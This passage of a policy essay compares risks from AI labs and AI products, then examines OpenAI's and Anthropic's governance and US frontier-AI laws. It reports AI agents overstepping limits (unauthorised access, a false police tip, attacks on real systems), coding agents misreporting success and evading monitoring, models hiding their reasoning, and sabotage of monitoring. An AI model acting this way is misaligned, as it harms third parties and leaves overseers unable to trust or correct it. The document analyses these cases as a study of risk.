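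In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a milder group of cases. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data without the required payment or permission, and run commands on someone else's server. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

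In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later.

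Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Ordinary training can produce it. Suppose a model scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for stopping. A workaround finishes the task 60% of the time, and the training program detects and penalises it 10% of the time. The workaround therefore scores an average of 0.6 minus a tenth of the penalty, so the model learns to stop only if the penalty is above 6.

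Profit may have played a small part here. Businesses pay for agents that can use websites, and they don't want agents that give up easily. But a university building such an agent would probably also reward it for finishing tasks. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

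Models may behave worse in tests than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose substantially lowered it. Some bad behaviour in tests may therefore come from misunderstanding what the tester wants.

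Anthropic likewise thinks its four hacking incidents are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. But misunderstanding can't fully explain the incidents. When Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked.

### Models that help build their successors

Companies also rely on unreleased models for everyday work. An Anthropic risk report from August described "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release, as noticeably better than earlier models at many internal tasks. Staff were using it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, running agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

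If a company trains its next model on data from the current one, the new model can inherit the current one's faults. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on the numbers, also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared when both had started as copies of the same model, and filtering the data did not remove it. A harmful tendency, such as hiding mistakes, might spread in the same way.

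A more serious possibility is sabotage risk, Anthropic's term for the risk that a model acting by itself contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The model might, for example, weaken the monitoring of other models. Suppose a lab's agents take 10 million actions a day, one in a million would do serious damage, and monitoring stops 99% of those. One damaging action would still get through every ten days on average.

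*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. In November, these sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The models also sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders expected a technical solution, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

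Some staff told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic had sold shares to the public five days before the report, and OpenAI also had investors to satisfy. Both companies replied that they were prepared to go slower. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements, and Anthropic said it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people may not speak for thousands of colleagues. Many employees own shares in these companies and could lose money if releases stopped, which makes their warnings more credible. However, stories about very powerful models can also attract investors.

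One proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell only products built with their help. That would keep a dangerous model away from the public, but the company would still profit from using it and have reason to use it widely. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Abilities that would be dangerous in other hands

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a general release. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested it on a simulated 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended company network. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

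Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The organisations included Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to The Blaze, an American news outlet. Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

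Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting the model, but it also got publicity and introductions to large customers. A lab can make such a decision without a commercial motive, though. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, when it was still a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell, because it feared people would use the model to produce propaganda.

Commercial pressure was easier to see after the restricted release. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Customers complained about its cost and unnecessary refusals. Anthropic updated its models to address these complaints as it prepared to sell shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Removing unnecessary refusals can make a model more useful without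 making it more dangerous, but the company has to judge correctly which refusals are unnecessary.

By December the AI Security Institute needed a much harder test. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If the true success rate in this set-up were under 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be below 5%.

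Real attacks would often be harder, because the simulated network had no security staff watching it and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a ChatGPT user could do. It is a better guide to what might happen if someone stole the model and ran it without OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI may not have intended to make GPT-5.5 so good at hacking. The institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Customers pay for programming ability and autonomy, so a company can create a dangerous ability while building a coding agent for them. A research lab that pursued programming ability for its own reasons would create the same danger.

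Criminals do not need the strongest models to cause harm. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record pace of software fixes. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, partly because attackers could use cheap open models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) notes that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

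Holding a model back may therefore give defenders only limited time. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones, and the gap was smaller in later tests. The institute warns that these results do not predict how soon open models will match the more recent jumps in hacking ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open models are harder to keep safe because their developers cannot withdraw them or update their safeguards. But companies with closed models also stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out.

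### Would labs be dangerous without customers?

The argument that they would has four steps:

1. A model acquires dangerous abilities in training, before anyone can buy it.
2. Its developer has to run it to find out what it can do, and tests can go wrong.
3. A lab with no customers would also train and test models, and would want to use them in its research.
4. Some risk from labs would therefore remain if nobody sold AI.

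The events of 2026 support this argument, especially the incidents at the AI Security Institute. Other sciences have had similar accidents. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox after catching it at the University of Birmingham's medical school, where researchers with no product to sell were studying the virus.

People who blame profit for AI risk can accept all four steps and still argue that customers' money determines how large the risk is and when it arrives. A university group could make every mistake described in this section, but it could not afford the computing power needed to build GPT-6.2 Astra.

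As a rough calculation, suppose a lab without customers has a tenth of OpenAI's computing power. It would reach OpenAI's present level in about 25 months if its computing power tripled every year, or about 40 months if it doubled. Society could use that time to improve safeguards, but nothing guarantees that it would.

The calculation also assumes that no government will provide more money, but a government that wants powerful models badly enough could pay for them even if consumers and businesses did not. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in early 2026 and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

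The reply seems right about much of the present risk, since commercial developers paid for the models in all these cases. It gives less reason to expect that removing the profit motive would keep the risk low for long.

### How the two kinds of harm compare

| | Harm from labs | Harm from products |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | At first, the developer and anyone whose systems the model can reach; after theft or loss of control, possibly everyone | Users, people close to them, and people whom users target |
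| How soon people notice | Sometimes months later, even inside the company | Often within days if the failure is common and public; much later if it is rare or gradual |
| Who can see the evidence | Mainly the developer | Users, reporters and researchers see some; the developer has the fullest records |
| Whether anyone can undo it | The developer can shut down its own copies but cannot recall stolen ones | The developer can change the product for everyone but cannot reverse a death |
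| Worst case | A global catastrophe, with a very uncertain probability | A very large number of separate injuries and deaths |

The differences in timing and evidence arise partly because far more people use public products than internal models. Hundreds of millions of people used the flattering version of ChatGPT, many posted its answers online, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Few people can complain about an internal model, and their employer may not let them do so publicly.

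The worst cases overlap more than the table shows. A company could cause a disaster by selling a model with Astra's hacking ability and weak safeguards, because any customer might use it to attack a hospital or a power grid. Both the lab's work, which created the ability, and the sale, which gave the attacker access to it, would have contributed to the harm.

### An agent that is both product and researcher

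Coding agents are difficult to classify as either commercial products or research tools. Anthropic sells Claude Code to programmers and also uses Claude to write most of its own code. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, largely built itself, and that an OpenAI model helped with its own training.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In around 2% of sessions, an agent seriously misrepresented its success. In one case, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. Agents also evaded monitoring in around 2% of sessions.

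An AI developer's agents could do more damage by misleading its researchers than by misleading its customers, even if they mislead researchers far less often. Suppose customers run a million sessions a day, researchers run 10,000, and agents mislead the user in 2% of each group's sessions. Agents would then mislead customers 20,000 times a day and researchers 200 times. Most of the misled customers would lose some time or end up with a bug. But a misled researcher might wrongly conclude that a new model had passed a safety test, and the company could then release that model to all its customers.

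Because the agent has the same fault in both places, it is more useful to classify each harm by where it began than to call the agent itself a product risk or a lab risk. A customer's deleted file is harm from a product, while a corrupted safety test is harm from a lab, even if its effects later reach customers.

Selling the agent also helped outsiders discover the fault. Zhang used sessions from a public collection and from Transluce, but developers normally keep their internal sessions secret. If a company kept its best agent in-house, the agent's mistakes wouldn't affect customers, but independent researchers would have much less chance to study them.

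### Which risk should come first?

Some AI researchers give priority to preventing catastrophe because nobody could recover from the worst outcome. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). On this view, society can correct a bad chatbot after seeing the damage, but may be unable to correct a model that escapes control.

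Others put present harm first because its victims are already known. In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised a call to pause the training of powerful AI. They argued that the call focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harm from existing systems, such as the exploitation of workers. Discussing a distant catastrophe may also suit companies, since it draws attention away from people who could sue them today.

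In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public, using experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harm, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments did not examine how governments divide their money and staff, where a trade-off is more likely.

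That trade-off depends on how much harm each dollar prevents. Suppose AI products kill 1,000 people a year, and spending $100 million on product safety would prevent 100 of those deaths. Suppose also that a lab disaster would kill 10 million people. Spending the same amount on lab safety would save as many lives on average if it reduced the yearly chance of disaster by one in 100,000.

People who think a disaster is fairly likely will expect good security to achieve far more than that. If the yearly chance is 1%, reducing it by a thousandth of its value would be enough. Sceptics reply that nobody can measure such a small change, so the money could be wasted without anyone knowing. They have a point, but the effect of product safeguards is also hard to measure when the harm is rare.

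A regulator with a small budget might reasonably start with products, where it can already see injured people and require specific changes. That would be a poor reason to leave labs until later, because outsiders may know little about harm there. Even Anthropic took seven months to find its own January incident.

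## Whether a company's structure can restrain the profit motive

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can replace a chief executive who gives up too much profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give some of this power to people who do not profit from the shares. These legal arrangements work only if somebody has the power to enforce them and wants to use it.

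### Nonprofit control, capped returns and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody can vote out its directors for earning too little. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control of it. A state attorney general can sue a nonprofit for abandoning its charitable purpose, but donors usually have much less power. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*.

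OpenAI also capped its investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Such a cap hardly affects an investor who expects to make ten times the investment, but it makes risky bets on huge returns less attractive. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly return 20 times the investment, while a reckless plan has a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth 100 times the investment on average, so investors prefer it. With the cap it is worth only 10 times, so they prefer the cautious plan.

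But the nonprofit would collect the other 900 times the investment if the reckless plan succeeded, so the cap gave the nonprofit, which controlled the company, its own financial reason to take the risk. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

The profit-making arms of both companies are now public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, says the company's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct affects.

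Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, so a charity worried about AI could afford enough shares to sue. The charity would probably lose, because courts accept almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably choose. The law therefore protects directors who give up profit for safety but does little to require that choice.

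### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so many of them had a financial reason to support his return, in addition to their loyalty to him.

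Gioino reports that the board dismissed Altman partly over safety concerns. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review instead attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. If the review is right, the board was not trying to restrain the profit motive. Either way, the directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them.

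*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that people appointed to protect a company's mission can harm both investors and the mission. Its main precedent is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the next few months, though the dispute may not have caused all of the loss. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

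Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed while the directors and several researchers most concerned about safety left. But three companies are too few to establish a rule, and a decision about an ice cream licence is a poor guide to one about a dangerous AI model. A board that fails to stop one release might also still make executives more careful about the next.

### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

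In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This gives the attorney general a specific promise to enforce, which the old structure lacked.

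Ordinarily, though, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to overrule that decision. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Fried told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board. Fried thinks its members are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were.

OpenAI has tried to keep some of the Foundation's directors separate from the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

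The Foundation's stake gives it a reason to want profitable releases as well. If a new model added $100 billion to OpenAI's value, the Foundation would be $26 billion richer and could give more to charity. Directors who sincerely want to do good could see that as a strong reason to release a model they had doubts about.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders designed the company's structure from the start, whereas OpenAI repeatedly adapted a nonprofit to its need for money. In 2023 Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies its chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, is another trustee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

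The trust owns a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven). The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

Another special share, Class F, belongs to a company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, so any four of them can control the result, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders.

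Ordinary investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each, and cannot win a general vote against the founders. Class N shares have no votes and belong mostly to strategic business partners. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters but no right to profits.

The founders' power begins to lapse when two or fewer of them, or their successors, remain, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story. The board would then switch to staggered three-year terms, which make it harder for a new owner to replace all the directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that stage.

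#### The power to overrule the trust

The trust has never been fully independent of the other shareholders. Its legal designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could change its powers, as a safeguard for investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders could not assess the trust without knowing how large that supermajority had to be, since a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to overrule the trust.

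As of October 2026, the rule for how shareholders could overrule Anthropic's trust was still not public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, found no such rule in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter did require Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

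The trust had also left one of its four board seats vacant since May, so its appointees did not hold the majority they otherwise would have. The board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Fried nonetheless prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because investors could remove the trust if it went too far. He expects trustees to push for moderate changes and back down when investors strongly object. That may make the arrangement last, but it also means the trust would be least able to stop a dangerous release if investors expected it to make them a fortune.

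Control over this safeguard seems to have shifted with the listing. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The founders' general voting majority is not enough to do this alone, so employees' limited votes could matter a great deal.

### If investors wanted a release that the trust opposed

Suppose Anthropic has built a model that would bring in $20 billion a year. The trustees think it is too dangerous to sell, but outside investors want it on the market. Whether Anthropic sells it depends mostly on the founders and employees.

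| Who wants the release | Who opposes it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investors | Trust and founders | No release. Investors can complain, sue or sell their shares, but they cannot elect a director. |
| Outside investors and founders | Trust and employees | The trust can win if its directors order the company to stop, and it can replace directors who refuse. |
| Outside investors, founders and employees | Trust | The trust loses, because the founders and employees can overrule it. |

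In the second case the trust would have to act quickly. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company and could release the model while the trustees were still looking for new directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing that explicitly required executives to leave such a decision to the board. A new board could still withdraw the model if it ran only on Anthropic's computers, but some of the harm might already have happened.

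The directors might also disagree with the trust that chose them, since they have a legal duty to balance several interests and need not follow the trustees' instructions. Two of them, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, have long experience of satisfying shareholders.

Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worry about AI, so employees might side with the trust. But many also own ordinary shares, separate from their Class E shares, and a profitable release would make the ordinary shares more valuable. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in 2023 and backed the chief executive.

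The structure is therefore a strong check on outside investors and a weaker one on the founders. Shareholders cannot easily remove the founders for slowing down, but the trust can stop the founders from speeding up only if its directors are willing to confront them and employees do not vote to overrule it.

### Going public or staying private

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale of shares. That would cover about two and a half years of its long-term spending commitments, at their average rate. For that period, at least, Anthropic should be better able to refuse an investor's demands.

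Suppliers can also put pressure on Anthropic without a vote, because it depends on their chips and credit. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, which halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could request from Google. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of shares.

Public shareholders can push down Anthropic's share price by selling. A lower price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares, so executives have reason to care about it even though shareholders cannot dismiss them. Anthropic warns buyers in its prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, which should make it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them about its priorities.

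Going public also forces a company to disclose more. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well AI companies are governed because the law requires these companies to publish so little. Much of what outsiders know about the share held by Anthropic's founders comes from the company's prospectus.

OpenAI had also filed confidentially to go public, but in September 2026 Altman said that doing so would be ill-advised. A good safety argument for staying private is that a private company does not have to explain a pause in training to stock market investors every quarter. OpenAI had paused some of its training a month earlier.

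Sceptics can point out that OpenAI's losses were growing, its revenue was rising more slowly than Anthropic's, and investors had already shown less interest in its shares. A disappointing sale would have embarrassed the company. Fried had suggested in June that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI might itself lower the share price, and that if it did, the company could ask the attorneys general to loosen its 2025 agreement.

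Some people in Silicon Valley and Washington go further and call the recent alarm about AI a coordinated campaign, a theory Albergotti rejects. Altman could sincerely worry about public shareholders and also know that it was a bad time to sell them shares. If OpenAI lists as soon as its results improve, the financial explanation will look more plausible. Staying private would not remove the profit motive, because private investors also expect a return.

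### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some people who worry about AI safety think these structures hardly matter. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A developer needs enormous amounts of computing power to stay at the frontier.
2. Only large technology companies and profit-seeking investors will provide it on that scale.
3. They will support only a developer that appears to pursue as much profit as possible, because they could otherwise support a less scrupulous rival.
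4. A developer that gives up profit for safety will therefore lose its funding and fall behind.
5. If a leading developer still has a structure meant to protect its mission, that structure has not yet cost investors much, and they or the executives will get rid of it when it does.

People who accept this argument usually conclude that the public should focus less on company boards and more on legislation. They add that profit can come to drive a developer even if its leaders aren't greedy, because executives can tell themselves that they must earn more to stay at the frontier and influence how the technology develops.

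The first premise is hard to dispute. The second describes the present well, although governments could also pay.

The third is weaker. Investors gave Safe Superintelligence billions of dollars though it had no product, and they bought Anthropic's shares despite the warning in its prospectus. They may have expected the safety promises to cost very little, or even to attract customers. But they evidently do not insist on controlling every decision, and an investor who expects to make a lot of money can tolerate a company that makes somewhat less than it could.

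The fourth premise treats small and large sacrifices alike. In the earlier model of the compute loop, steady outside funding triples a company's revenue every year. If one company gives up a tenth of its computing power for safety work that brings in no revenue, its revenue grows 2.7-fold a year instead. After three years, its revenue is 27% below that of an otherwise identical rival, and its models are a little less than half a step behind. If it gave up half of its computing power, after three years its revenue would be 87.5% below the rival's and its models would be three steps behind. Large sacrifices therefore leave a company far behind, but it can make modest ones and still compete, unless customers all switch to the best model as soon as it appears.

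OpenAI's history supports the fifth premise fairly well. Its nonprofit board failed to remove Altman, and OpenAI dropped its cap on returns when it needed more money. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati each left OpenAI and started a company without a body like Anthropic's trust. But outside officials can make a company's structure harder to abandon. The nonprofit still controls OpenAI on paper, partly because two state attorneys general could object to the restructuring.

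#### Decisions that cost money

One way to test whether a company's structure restrains the profit motive is to look for decisions that gave up profit for safety or ethics. These decisions are hard to interpret, because turning down profitable work can also improve a company's reputation, and anyone determined to find a profit motive afterwards usually can. It helps to ask what effect on profit the company could reasonably have expected when it made the decision.

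Anthropic says in its prospectus that it chose not to develop image and video generators, although they were commercially attractive, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. This is only mild evidence that it gave up profit, because OpenAI's video app cost more to run than it could earn, and Anthropic probably made more profit by using its chips to serve programmers.

In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund for public benefit, subject to shareholders' approval. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $75 billion, which is a cost to the other shareholders. The board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). After one such rise, the fund could own 7% of the company, a stake worth more than twice the original. The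 founders have also pledged to give 80% of their own shares to charity.

These gifts affect who benefits from Anthropic's profits, but they give the company no reason to pursue them more slowly. A founder who plans to give the money away may feel more justified in earning it.

The dispute with the Defense Department in February 2026 is a better test, because Anthropic risked losing business over what customers could do with its model. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. The department stopped working with the company and labelled it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

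The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. The label was potentially far more expensive, because many large companies do some military work and might have stopped using Claude to avoid trouble. Anthropic could have avoided this by accepting the department's terms. OpenAI made a deal with the department, although it said the deal contained similar limits.

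The refusal also brought Anthropic some benefits. Its app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart within days, and the company's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, though mostly for other reasons. The refusal may also have helped it keep employees who would have hated to see their work used for surveillance. Anthropic's leaders could have predicted some of this goodwill, but they could not have known that it would outweigh the loss of government business and the risk to other contracts.

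The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that a frontier developer can take a serious commercial risk for reasons other than profit. It is weaker evidence that the trust can restrain the profit motive, because Dario Amodei and his executives publicly led the refusal, and there is no public sign that the trustees had to push them into it. A chief executive with different priorities could have signed, and the trustees would then have had to decide whether to replace him over a government contract.

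## Which rules reach products and which reach labs

Some AI laws, here called developer rules, apply to an organisation because of the models it trains. Others, here called product rules, apply because of facts about a product's use, such as how many people use it, whether they are children, or whether it injures someone. Product rules usually don't apply until the public can use a model, so dangers that begin inside a lab are mostly left to developer rules.

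### Developer rules

California passed the first American law specifically for frontier developers, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so most large developers cannot ignore these laws.

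All three laws use the same thresholds. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A *large* frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. At the chip prices assumed earlier for Apertus, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. The larger Apertus model used about a sixteenth of that computation.

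| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; summarise risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents, and registration with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
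| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Placing a model on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the largest models, also test for and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
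| US pre-release access | Hacking ability, measured by a classified test | Give the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get the model (voluntary) | None in the order | Order signed in June 2026 |

#### How far the state laws reach into labs

The state laws explicitly cover internal deployment. A large developer's framework must explain how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the state must agree to the change.

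These duties concern only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The risk that a chatbot will contribute to many separate suicides does not meet this definition, because they would not be a single incident.

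The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's parameters, or the loss of control of a model, only if it leads to death or injury or causes a catastrophe. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Most of the laboratory accidents of 2026 would probably not qualify, including the four in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems.

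Under SB 53, developers write their own frameworks and can change them, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause training, but it did not require the company to keep that promise. It does prohibit a company from breaking a promise that is still in its framework.

The fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. New York originally set fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original version would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban, and neither does California's.

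Labs without customers can fall outside some of these rules. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, presumably earns far less than the $500 million annual revenue threshold. Even if it trained a model above the computing threshold, it would not have to publish a framework or tell California about internal use. It would have to report a critical incident, but California and New York penalize only large developers for failing to do so. Legislators wanted to spare small companies, and revenue is a reasonable sign of whether a company can afford lawyers, but it is a poor sign of whether its models are dangerous.

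New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and Empire AI, a computing consortium for researchers. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) cover only nongovernmental organisations, so a government laboratory could train a dangerous model in New York without any duty under the RAISE Act.

Illinois tries to reduce reliance on developers' reports about themselves by using outside auditors. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. But the developer chooses the auditor, who checks whether the company has substantially complied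 with the law, not whether its models are safe. The law firm also expects a shortage of people who know both auditing and AI safety.

#### Europe's market test

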